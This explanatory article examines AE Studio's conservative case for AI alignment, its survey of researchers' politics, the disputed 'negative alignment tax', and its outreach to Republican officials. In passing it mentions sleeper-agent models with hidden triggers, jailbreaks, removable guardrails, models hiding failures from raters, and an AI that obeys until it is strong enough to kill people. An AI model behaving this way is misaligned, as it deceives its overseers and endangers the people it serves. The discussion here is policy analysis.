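# AE Studio's conservative case for AI alignment and its outreach to Republicans in Washington

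## AE Studio and the post of November 2024

AE Studio is a software consultancy in Los Angeles that also runs a research lab on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. On November 15, 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won his second term as US president, the firm's Cameron Berg and colleagues published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. They set out arguments they had been pitching to Republican lawmakers for months in case Trump won, and they asked more people in the field to do the same. Readers gave the post 208 points, the second-highest score among the AE Studio posts on Berg's author page, and left 67 comments, some of them long and critical.

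The underlying worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In most versions of the argument, the danger comes with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If such a system pursued goals that nobody intended, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Developers today shape their models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. AE Studio argues on its current web page, *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, that RLHF and similar methods train the behavior but leave the underlying model unaligned, and that this is why users can talk a new model out of its refusals within hours of its release.

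### A consultancy with a research lab

Judd Rosenblatt founded AE Studio in 2016 to build machine-learning systems and apps for companies that lacked the skills to build their own. Its customers have included the Brazilian airline Azul and the language-course publisher Pimsleur. It has no outside investors, and in May 2026 it said it had a staff of about 150.

Around 2021, before it turned to alignment research, AE Studio was working on brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. It hoped that these would one day enhance human intelligence enough to help with the alignment problem. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in quick succession. By its own account, AE Studio came to think that the interfaces would arrive too late, noticed how few people were working on alignment, and started working on it too. AE Studio's *About AE* dates the switch to 2022.

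Consulting profits paid for the new lab, and in 2025 the firm still described its alignment work as self-funded. The lab now calls itself grant-funded, takes commissions, and has projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But when Berg and his colleagues were going around Washington in 2024, they could tell Republicans, unusually for AI safety advocates, that their company was spending its own money on the cause.

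The lab spends its money on "neglected approaches", the firm's name for alignment ideas that get little funding. It published an agenda under that name in December 2023. The firm reasons that nobody knows which idea will work, and money and talent are concentrated in a few popular ones, so it is worth trying many unpopular ones at once, even if each is a long shot. If every idea has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n ideas succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For illustration, twenty ideas with a 3% chance each give about 46%. This calculation assumes the ideas are independent. If they would all fail for the same reason, say because a sufficiently capable system can defeat any training method, trying twenty is hardly better than trying one.

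### Six conservatives in about 375

Berg and his colleagues treated talking to conservatives as one more neglected approach. They pointed out that more than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers the firm had surveyed earlier in 2024 did not identify as conservative. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, supplies much of AI safety's staff and money.

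The survey behind the number began in February 2024, when AE Studio, in *Survey for alignment researchers!*, invited people to fill in an anonymous online form and promised to donate $40 to a safety organization of their choice for each researcher who did. When a reader asked who counted as an alignment researcher, the firm encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond. A second form went to effective altruists outside technical alignment work. The firm found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It published the results in May in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) presented the alignment half separately in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

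Politics was a small part of a long questionnaire about personality, moral values and research priorities. Respondents labeled their own politics, and many wrote in affiliations that the firm "somewhat crudely lumped" together as "Other".

| Group | Respondents (approx.) | Conservative | Conservative share | Progressive to some extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | about 80% |
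| Alignment researchers | 125 | 4 | 3.2% | about 55% |
| Both | 375 | 6 | 1.6% | about 72% |

The percentages in the third row, calculated from the first two rows, support the firm's figure of "more than 98%" for the two groups combined. Among alignment researchers alone, the share is nearer 97%. The EA sample is larger and more progressive, so it raises the combined percentage.

The "other than conservative" category includes people who are not on the left, since more than 40% of the alignment researchers called themselves neither progressive nor conservative. The same people leaned towards liberty on a scale of moral values that included resistance to government control and support for a right to personal wealth. The 98% could therefore include libertarians who dislike regulation as much as Republican senators do. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, which the firm associates with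 conservatism, so the shortage seems real on a second measure too. But traditional conservatives are scarcer than people with whom a free-market Republican could get along.

If the 375 respondents had been a random sample, six conservatives would put the true share somewhere between about 0.6% and 3.5%. But they were volunteers whom the firm reached through two forums, so that range may not apply. One reader who had given up on the form halfway guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and had time to spare, and doubted that established researchers would answer a little-known company. Berg responded to such doubts by saying that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year. Respondents also included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety lab Redwood Research.

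That answers the question about seniority reasonably well, but it leaves open whether conservatives in the field read those forums less or were less inclined to fill in the form. The respondents also seem to be clustered. Of the 93 alignment respondents for whom the firm listed a donation, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, which suggests that many came through that program. Employers included Dalhousie University in Canada and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so some respondents were probably not choosing between Democrats and Republicans. Still, the exact figure hardly matters here. Even if the survey missed two conservatives for every one it counted, their share would be below 5%, in a field that was about to need a Republican government to listen to it.

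Commenters offered theories about why there are so few conservatives, but no data, and the survey results can't be used to decide between them. One blamed the expectation in rationalist circles (the community around LessWrong) that members use people's preferred pronouns. Another thought the militant atheism of the forum's early years had put conservatives off long before that, and several people mentioned Berkeley.

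### Why it mattered after the election

The firm had already mentioned this problem in passing in its May survey write-up. It compared the lack of conservatives in the two communities it surveyed with the same lack in universities, and warned that this could cause trouble as the two communities moved into policy advocacy.

Outreach to Republicans had become urgent by November 2024 because they were about to control the federal government and hardly anyone in AI alignment could approach them as a fellow conservative. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, by Berg and his colleagues, said their time in power would "almost certainly" be a critical period for AGI. When a commenter found "almost certainly" too confident, the reply was that it referred to important developments on the way to AGI during Trump's term, and that AGI itself might come later.

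They also thought that AI safety was becoming a partisan issue. They wrote that the left had too often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias, and that the right was in danger of dismissing every safety concern as "woke AI", a conservative label for systems with progressive politics trained into them. Their evidence was thin. They cited one letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures, signed by five Democrats and no Republicans, and said they suspected that a similar letter six to eight months earlier would have had signatures from both parties.

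A comment under the post is better evidence. The commenter, who described himself as a centrist who had been voting for conservatives and a severe skeptic of AI doom, wrote that public talk of alignment seemed to mean alignment with the "very leftist companies" that make the models, when it ought to mean alignment with the user. He asked why a conservative should favor that. The usual definition of alignment refers to what "developers or users" intend, and most people in the field overlook the "or", but for this man the whole dispute was over which of the two it should be. He is only one commenter, but his complaint is specific, and a speech about extinction does not answer it.

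Another reader objected that any mention of party or ideology makes an issue more partisan, as happened with masks during the Covid pandemic, and that a good argument should work without it. He compared the authors to a bug in a glue trap that puts in another leg to push itself free. They replied that the bug was already stuck, because the left had spent almost a year attaching unrelated social causes to AI safety and people in Washington were losing sight of the fact that avoiding catastrophe is not a partisan goal. The two sides disagreed about how far the polarization had gone by late 2024. If it had barely started, a post with "conservative" in its title was a risk for little gain, but if it was well under way, keeping quiet about politics would have done nothing to change the field's reputation. The authors had spent months talking to congressional staff and were in a better position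 to judge than most of their readers, though they also had a project to defend.

### The five arguments

Berg and his colleagues made their case under five headings. They first claimed that keeping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative "in the most fundamental sense". They then described their meetings with Republican policymakers and the large public and private research effort they had proposed there. Third, they cited signs that Trump and people close to him, including Elon Musk, already took the danger seriously. Fourth, they argued that avoiding an AI catastrophe is not a partisan goal, and that government should fund research rather than impose restrictive rules. Finally, they argued that to beat China in the race for AGI, the United States has to lead in safety as well as capability, since an AGI outside American control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese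 one.

AE Studio wrote the post's arguments for a rather small group of conservatives. One commenter noticed that the post never mentioned Christianity and wondered how many ordinary conservatives the authors had talked to. They replied that they were aiming at policymakers and thinkers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives.

### Does preservation favor a policy?

The opening argument, the most philosophical of the five, is that alignment is a conservative project, whatever the politics of the people who work on it. The reasoning is that conservatives want to preserve civilization's core institutions and achievements and build on them, and alignment research tries to keep new technology anchored to "our core values".

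Berg and his colleagues took Herman Kahn, a military strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, as their model of the right temperament. Kahn became famous for "thinking the unthinkable" because he systematically analyzed thermonuclear war and its aftermath when most people refused to. Berg and his colleagues wanted Republicans to approach AI catastrophe in the same spirit, which they contrasted with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke or regulate away innovation".

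The argument seems sound as a way to get conservatives to listen. The skeptical commenter immediately called the heading "completely true" and added his own reasons: conservatives dislike sudden, badly thought-out change and outside forces taking control. But very few people of any party oppose the survival of humanity, and Berg and his colleagues all but concede this when they describe Kahn's outlook as intuitive to "conservatives and liberals alike". The argument can remove a reason for not listening, the suspicion that AI alignment is the other side's cause.

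Wanting to preserve civilization does not determine which policy a person will support. The same skeptic agreed with the goal but said that conservatives generally consider an AI takeover incredibly unlikely because they have heard the left overstate so many other dangers. A person who believes that can want to preserve civilization and still conclude that the government should do nothing, or even that new regulators are the likelier threat to the institutions he cares about. Someone who thinks that AGI is close and alignment far from solved may want to stop building it; in the firm's survey, over 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A China hawk can start from the same premise and want faster development. These people share a value but disagree about the facts: how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and which measures would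 make it less likely.

Kahn's example doesn't settle the question either, because people who study a disaster dispassionately can still reach different conclusions. Another commenter pointed out that Ronald Reagan, an undisputed conservative, negotiated arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. The Cold War is therefore as good a precedent for an AI treaty as for a research race.

Berg and his colleagues drew a policy from this premise. In the paragraph after Kahn, they wrote that a conservative approach to alignment "doesn't require slowing progress", nor does it require developers to stop releasing their models openly. Neither claim follows from a preference for keeping what exists over gambling with it. Taken alone, that preference supports caution, if it supports any policy, and a few sentences later they praised "careful stewardship" over "unbounded acceleration". The most detailed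 critic in the comments welcomed the outreach to Republicans but could not see how they had reached their conclusion, and thought it harmful to tell lawmakers that no slowdown was needed. The conclusion depends on a further factual claim, which has nothing conservative about it, that alignment research makes AI systems more useful, so a country can have both safety and speed.

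## Arguing that alignment makes American AI stronger

That factual claim carries most of what Berg and his colleagues told Republicans about China and regulation. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Alignment research makes AI systems more capable.
2. So the United States can invest in it without giving up any of its lead.
3. So the country doesn't need to slow AI development down to be safe.

If alignment research strengthens AI enough to justify the resources it takes, the second step follows fairly easily. The third needs more support, because such research could still arrive too late or never solve the problem. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, Berg and his colleagues made the first step conditional and conceded that many of their ideas are more plausible if it is true, but they attached no such condition to the sentence about not slowing down.

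### From a speculation to a selling point

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano suggests either persuading developers to accept the tax or finding methods that reduce it. Beren (2023), in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, argued that parts of the tax are already close to zero. For instance, no customer today wants an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so a developer who rules out such planning loses almost nothing.

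In September 2024 Berg posted *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which extended the scale below zero. A technique has a negative alignment tax if it makes a system more capable by making it aligned. AE Studio reasoned that companies will build ever more powerful AI whatever anyone tells them, because there is so much money in it. It concluded that the most useful safety technique is one companies would adopt out of greed. Ideally, the technique would eliminate existential risk and improve AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

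The firm called this "fairly speculative and optimistic" at the time, and said it would be unwise to push ahead with capabilities work before robust techniques of this kind existed. By February 2025 it wanted the field to tell Washington that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". Such a big change in five months would need good new evidence to justify it.

Some of the early support for this argument was only opinion. In the firm's survey of alignment researchers, about 70% rejected the statement that alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities should not be done, and about 65% rejected the statement that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work. But as one commenter complained, both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and "mutually exclusive"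 means no overlap. A researcher who thinks alignment will be ruinously expensive could still reject both.

### One essay for two audiences

AE Studio made the firmer version of the claim in an essay it published twice, as *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* on LessWrong and as *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* on its own site. Most of the text is the same, including a list of ten research papers and three policy proposals, but a few passages differ.

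| Passage | On LessWrong | On AE Studio's site |
|---|---|---|
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power, once a luxury and now often cheaper than fossil fuels | The F-16, a light fighter that military leaders first dismissed as impractical |
| Example of falling costs | Solar: from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance: from million-dollar prototypes to affordable components |
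| How to treat conservatives | "Them" as equal partners | "Us conservatives" as equal partners |
| A pause in AI development | An extreme proposal, though a global pause may become plausible later | An extreme proposal |
| Aligning superintelligent systems | Methods like those in the ten papers almost certainly won't be enough | No such warning |

Changing the analogy is ordinary salesmanship, and "clean energy" would have been an odd way to win over Republicans in 2025. But the LessWrong version has a footnote about Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that switched to renewable power in 2015 because it was cheaper. That example might have appealed to Republicans, but the version for them didn't include it.

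The two analogies also support slightly different arguments. Solar power became cheap after decades of research and government support, so it is a precedent for accepting a tax until it goes away. In AE Studio's account, the F-16 was simply better than its heavier rivals, which suggests there was no tax to begin with.

The missing warning matters more, because many LessWrong readers already doubted that current methods would work on a superintelligence, while a congressional staffer might never have considered the question. AE Studio did tell conservatives about the danger itself. On a podcast from City Journal (2025), the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rosenblatt said that an AI might follow its instructions until it was more powerful than people and then kill them. But someone who read only the military version would not learn that the firm expected the cited methods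 to fall short against such a system.

### RLHF, o1 and R1

AE Studio's main example is RLHF. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous, and companies that may care little about extinction now use it because it makes their products better. GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than the raw model it was built from. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic reported that this sort of training made its large models more capable, while models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some ability. Rosenblatt, apparently referring to the same work, told City Journal that above that size alignment features "consistently enhance performance", which is a broad claim to base on one company's results with one family of methods.

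It is also unclear which part of RLHF produces the gain. Raters typically reward answers for being helpful and harmless. A commenter under *The case for a negative alignment tax* guessed that a model would lose nothing and might get more capable if its raters were told to ignore harmlessness, since users already complain about refusals. AE Studio answered that RLHF explains much of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version, a difference that goes far beyond refusals. That's true, but it doesn't show that rewarding harmlessness contributed. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the harmlessness reward and comparing the results.

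Another commenter thought that RLHF makes the overall situation worse because it trains models to avoid only the actions that people can recognize as bad. The remaining failures go unnoticed, and researchers lose track of the problem. AE Studio called this "empirically false" for current models, which without such training would explain to anyone how to make anthrax. Both could be right, since AE Studio was talking about misuse today and the commenter about more capable systems later. AE Studio also partly agrees with the commenter. It considers RLHF its best example of a safety technique that makes AI more useful, but doesn't think it will solve the alignment problem.

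The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, seemed to offer newer evidence. AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1, which did four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The firm credited rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The jailbreak test does measure safety, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 that way.

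Rosenblatt's claim about R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is weaker. He said R1 "strongly reinforces" the idea of a negative tax because DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to improve the structure of the model's reasoning, making its reasoning more transparent and the model better at math. Readable reasoning helps people check a model, but almost anyone would call training a model to solve harder math problems capabilities research, and he offered no measurement showing that R1 was better aligned as a result. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that R1's guardrails were easy to remove, as were those of leading American models that customers can retrain.

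### What the ten papers measure

The essay's main attempt at systematic evidence is a list of ten papers. By AE Studio's summaries, four of them are mainly about getting more answers right. One has a model check its own reasoning on math and common-sense questions, another trains models to criticize wrong solutions, and a third has a model generate and recombine candidate answers to planning tasks. The fourth gives models feedback on each step of a math problem. AE Studio says this also makes the reasoning easier to interpret, which would help people check it, but the benchmark results it mentions are for math.

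Two papers on the list measure harmlessness. *Aligner* (2024) adds a small model that corrects a larger one's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest. A 2024 paper on RLHF with several objectives reports gains on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor together. These are the best evidence on the list for a negative alignment tax, at least for chatbots of that period. Two others are about reducing made-up facts in answers based on retrieved documents and steering a model's outputs more precisely, which are at least goals a safety researcher would share.

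*Shepherd* (2023) comes closest to the long-term problem. It describes a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, that finds errors in other models' answers. Human judges preferred its critiques to those of much larger models. To supervise systems more capable than themselves, people will probably need weaker systems that can check stronger ones. But finding mistakes in a chatbot's answers is much less than catching a system that deliberately hides its mistakes.

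The tenth paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), is an odd choice because it starts from the problem that RLHF makes a model lose some of what it learned earlier. Lin and colleagues averaged the model's internal weights from before and after RLHF, which balanced alignment and the original abilities better than more complicated remedies did. AE Studio's summary says the method keeps the loss "minimal", but that is still a small positive tax, and it comes from RLHF, the firm's favorite example.

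Whether the accuracy papers count depends on what "alignment" means. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if alignment means doing what the user intends, a chess program that wins more games is better aligned, because its programmers intend it to win. On that definition, the first step of AE Studio's argument is almost automatically true, but it adds little, since nobody in Washington needed persuading that more accurate AI is an advantage. Alignment meant to prevent extinction has to hold when the system is more capable than the people checking it. Judging by AE Studio's summaries, none of the ten papers tests that.

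### Some alignment research, or enough of it

The most detailed critic in the comments on *Making a conservative case for alignment* thought the argument conflated two claims. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that some alignment research makes AI more capable. The second is that a body of research sufficient to solve the problem, and likely to be finished in time, makes AI more capable. Only the second would let lawmakers skip a slowdown. According to the critic, AE Studio would have to believe roughly that pursuing innovation efficiently, with some alignment-flavored work mixed in, will very probably produce enough safety before an irreversible catastrophe. The critic thought this "near-certainly false" and asked for any version of it that the authors would give even a 5% chance of being true.

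AE Studio had conceded part of this two months earlier, when it agreed with a commenter that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI. The firm said it had a narrower interest in techniques so good that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would switch to them and abandon the unsafe alternatives. It also argued more broadly that the world is moving "full steam ahead" regardless, so the realistic alternative is a race without such techniques. That is a good reason to look for them, but it doesn't do much to support the third step, since a lawmaker who can vote for a slowdown helps decide whether the race continues.

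In a comment on the "clean energy" essay, one reader argued that alignment should advance as fast as possible because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. Another replied that alignment research could itself affect the date. If it makes AI more capable, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve the problem.

The same critic objected to a line AE Studio had quoted from Anthropic's 2022 paper, which described aligned behavior as "just another capability". The critic wrote that the ability to behave well is a capability, but the tendency to do so is not. A con artist, for example, knows how an honest person acts. Much of the difficulty with today's models is making them able to do what people want, so alignment and capability improve together. Once a system can cause a catastrophe on its own, it will certainly be able to behave well, and the difficulty will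 be getting it to do so reliably. The critic saw no reason to expect alignment and capability to keep improving together at that point.

A commenter raised a similar objection, arguing that an agent pursuing one goal must do worse at it if it also has to serve somebody else's. AE Studio replied that engineers should make other people's welfare part of the agent's own goals, so that the two don't conflict. It also suspected that many social skills may require such a design. It may be right about that, but the September post says such designs would work "if implemented into AI systems in the right ways", and the critic remarked that this phrase contains almost all of the problem.

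### Can the tax fall below zero?

Several commenters thought a negative alignment tax impossible by definition. Take the lowest cost of training any system with a given level of capability, and then the lowest cost of training an aligned system with the same capability. Every aligned system is also a system, so the second figure can't be lower than the first:

alignment tax = (lowest cost, aligned) − (lowest cost, any system) ≥ 0

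If ordinary training costs $100 million and a new aligned method gets the same capability for $90 million, AE Studio would report an alignment tax of minus 10%, because it compares the new method with the old one. The lowest-cost definition compares the cheapest aligned system with the cheapest system of any kind. Both would cost $90 million, so the tax would be zero.

AE Studio worried about "a definitions dispute", and this is partly one. A lawmaker who wants to know whether the research would set the country back can use the firm's definition, which shows that it would not, because training has become $10 million cheaper. But suppose a rival company removes the part of the new method that makes the system safe and gets the cost down to $85 million. The tax is still minus 10% by AE Studio's definition, but by the lowest-cost definition it is now $5 million, or about 6%, and a company that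 cares only about winning will save the money. The lowest-cost definition is therefore the better guide to whether the market will deliver safety unaided, which is what AE Studio was promising. A negative tax in the firm's sense is enough for that only if nobody can separate the useful part of the method from the safe part.

Neither side had data on systems capable of causing a catastrophe by themselves, so both relied on bets. AE Studio thought it "quite safe to bet" that a Republican government would not tolerate a significant positive alignment tax. The critic, who wrote that "Republicans are more flexible than reality", would have bet at least ten to one that Republicans would come to tolerate one before alignment research produced a negative tax on such systems, but did not know how to settle the bet.

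### A small tax instead of a negative one

In 2025, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, showed how to make the case to China hawks without claiming a negative alignment tax. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepted that safety rules cost something and estimated how much. The leading bills at the time mostly required the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the testing at about $25 million per company, at most about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total nearer 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of demands.

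Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2% more, that lead shrinks to about 9.8 times (10/1.02). He said selling advanced chips to China could cut it to about two times. By the same arithmetic, the lead would still be fivefold if safety measures doubled the cost of training.

His estimate covers paperwork and testing, and nobody knows what it would cost to align a superintelligence. He also left out a full pause, which he said most supporters want only if China joins. But his argument would still hold if alignment turned out to be expensive, and AE Studio's would not. A senator who was told that safety is free may feel cheated when the costs appear. The evidence comes closer to supporting the claim that the country can afford it.

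### Open-source models

Berg and his colleagues defended their relaxed view of open models in a footnote to *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They credited open-source work with many of the field's advances and agreed with Beren that releasing open models was very unlikely to do net harm until those models were themselves pushing the frontier of AI capabilities.

Two months later DeepSeek released R1, an open model that could compete with the best American ones. On the City Journal podcast in February 2025, Rosenblatt still called open source the best thing there is for alignment, but also "fundamentally extremely risky". He cited Anthropic's research on sleeper agents, models with hidden behavior that a trigger can activate. He said China could release such a model, and companies across the West could build on it with no way of detecting the hidden behavior until it attacked their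 infrastructure. He didn't think R1 was a sleeper agent, but he couldn't rule it out. He also expected open models to make biological weapons easier to build, and he wanted some oversight of them.

This is consistent with the footnote, whose condition R1 had nearly met. It is harder to reconcile with the main text's message that a conservative approach does not interfere with open release. Oversight means little unless someone inspects a model before its release, and inspection takes time and money. Rosenblatt was therefore asking for a small alignment tax, at least for open models.

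## Winning a hearing from Republican officials

Berg and his colleagues write in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that they got Republicans to listen mostly by explaining the technology and holding back their requests. They met representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staffers and researchers at influential think tanks. They described themselves as fairly new to policy work and still learning.

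### Explain first, ask later

They started with technical basics, including how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and engineers can't tell from those numbers why it gives a particular answer. The firm also explained scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage, so before a company builds its next model, it can be fairly sure the model will be better. Companies can therefore keep making systems more powerful without understanding them. Berg and his colleagues wrote that explaining this "consistently" led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments.

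They also gave examples of security weaknesses at major AI labs and of Chinese theft of intellectual property, which they said made the urgency clear. Someone who doubts that a machine could ever take over can still worry about a spy copying an American model. But theft and misalignment are different problems, and a staffer could leave such a meeting wanting only better security.

Before promoting any initiative, the firm wanted officials to "feel the AGI", slang for grasping intuitively how much artificial general intelligence would change. It reported that once they did, officials began proposing remedies themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, and getting the Pentagon to prepare for AGI.

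The skeptical commenter who votes for conservatives thought it important to let people find their own solutions. He reasoned that if accepting the danger of AI seems to commit someone to a policy he is sure is wrong, he may conclude that the danger isn't real. The commenter advised sticking to the facts, because nobody has a real solution yet and the parties mostly share the relevant values. The firm called his comment a good distillation of the main bottlenecks. The firm's method does, however, give up some control over the remedy, and a newly alarmed official may decide that the answer is to build AGI first.

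### What supports the account

All of this comes from the firm's own account. Berg and his colleagues named none of the officials, did not count the meetings, and described nobody who stayed unconvinced. Nobody gave the same briefing without the conservative framing for comparison, so explaining scaling laws to people who had never heard of them may have mattered more than the framing. Congressional staffers are also expected to be polite to visitors, so they may have seemed more persuaded than they were.

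The LessWrong dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* gives a public account of this kind of work. In it, Akash, who had worked on AI governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported having about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. The interviewer remarked that there didn't seem to be many public resources on what such outreach looks like.

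There is outside evidence that lawmakers came to take AGI more seriously, but it doesn't involve AE Studio. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a House hearing on AI and the Chinese Communist Party at which members showed an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Its first example was a Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, who said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it's safe".

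Some Republicans may not have needed much persuading. Berg and his colleagues pointed out that Trump had described "super duper AI" as frightening, and that his daughter Ivanka had endorsed *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series predicting AGI within a few years. If people around Trump were already worried, the firm's method deserves less credit for a friendly reception.

### Who should speak

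The firm said officials were receptive when it approached them "as authentically in-group". It asked for "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" and warned others against faking allegiance. The skeptic agreed, writing that people resist an argument that might be a trick and can't easily tell whether someone from the other side is being honest, so a fellow conservative is better placed to calm fears of a hidden agenda.

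This advice is slightly awkward for AE Studio. Its writers described themselves in 2024 as "conservative-leaning voices", but its 2025 essay included the phrase "us conservatives" only in the version on its own site. The firm's employees may simply have mixed politics, but a suspicious staffer who found both versions could reasonably ask which one to believe.

The field also has few genuine conservatives to send. More than half of the comments discussed why, but most of that discussion was about pronoun norms and transgender issues, and it hardly mentioned Congress. One of the few commenters to return to lawmakers suspected that the in-person community in Berkeley was less tolerant of dissent than LessWrong. He reasoned that if that community was hostile to conservatives, the field would have fewer people able to deal with conservative legislators.

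Another commenter recommended "once again" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, go on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. A guest on such a show doesn't need to be conservative, because the audience already trusts the host.

### Whether to mention party

The reader who compared the authors to a bug in a glue trap also posed a dilemma. An argument that depends on what conservatives in particular believe will almost unavoidably put off somebody else, and one that doesn't could be made without mentioning conservatives. The authors replied that AI safety was already becoming partisan, which addresses the timing but not the dilemma. A better answer is that people can reach the same conclusion from different premises, and a speaker may reasonably start from the ones his listeners hold. That works in a private meeting but is riskier in a public post, where everyone else can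 read it.

The commenter who thought this "might be the most important alignment idea in a while" wanted to go further. He said polarization had "completely derailed" climate change, another new, science-based concern. Since Democrats seemed likely to take up AI safety, he suggested putting existential risk, at least, on the conservative side for the next four years. He hoped conservative fears of extinction or obsolescence would then coexist with liberal fears about bias and harm to artists. AE Studio held that avoiding catastrophe is not a partisan issue. The commenter's plan might balance the two sides, or it might give Democrats the same reason for suspicion that Republicans have now.

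A campaign group called Humans First later tried working across party lines. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), its March 2026 meeting in a New York church hall brought together an associate of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and an organizer who had become known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally of January 6, 2021. Kremer said that the bipartisan version was a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different words and worked in completely different ways.

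Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI oversight, said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It has ties to one political action committee that supports Republicans, another that supports Democrats, and a third that is bipartisan. This structure is closer to AE Studio's approach because the cause stays bipartisan while each party hears about it from people on its own side.

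### Which conservatives

Berg told the commenter markdon that the firm was aiming at policymakers instead of ordinary conservatives, which makes sense for briefing congressional staff. But Republican policymakers also disagree with one another. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (March 2026) described a split over children's safety online. Some Republicans wanted to hold platforms liable for harm, while others preferred lighter rules on transparency and parental controls. After a court verdict on the subject, Senator Josh Hawley called for a ban on AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack called the verdict "more of a level-setter" than a bombshell. A pitch built on innovation and light regulation would probably appeal more to Cammack than to Hawley.

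In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, spoke to the kind of audience markdon had in mind. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staffers, and Miller thought most of the audience would call themselves Christian.

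He had found that many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would ruin even if humanity survived it. He warned that AI tutors would teach children whatever values their makers chose, that permanent unemployment would leave every family dependent on the state, and that artificial partners would put young people off marriage. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate and called superintelligence a false god.

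| | AE Studio's meetings and post, 2024 | Miller's talk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Officials, senior staff, think-tank researchers | National conservatives, many of them religious |
| Main appeal | How AI works, lab security, American leadership | Survival, education, work, marriage, religion |
| The AI industry | Possible supporters and funders | People to stigmatize and ostracize |
| China | A rival to beat on capability and safety | A country racing America off the same cliff |
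| Remedy | More alignment research, no slowdown required | A global shutdown of superintelligence development |

Miller judged his talk "pretty successful" because it brought good questions and follow-up from conservative media. AE Studio was also pleased with its meetings. Since Miller and AE Studio wanted nearly opposite policies, a friendly reception is weak evidence of which policy conservatives will support. Different conservatives may have liked each message, or an audience may enjoy being addressed in its own terms whatever policy the speaker wants.

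AE Studio's China argument would probably have done badly at that conference. Another speaker, Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the government's case for beating China as a demand that Americans give up a happier future for their children and grandchildren.

On LessWrong, Kaj Sotala wrote that he had expected to strongly upvote Miller's post, because finding common ground with conservatives seemed a very good aim, but he found it "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists" among the people who, he said, treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala feared that sympathetic listeners would discount the people who had worked hardest on the technical problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety work was often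 "little more than safety-washing" by AI companies. A Republican who shares that view of safety work will have little patience with a firm seeking money for alignment research.

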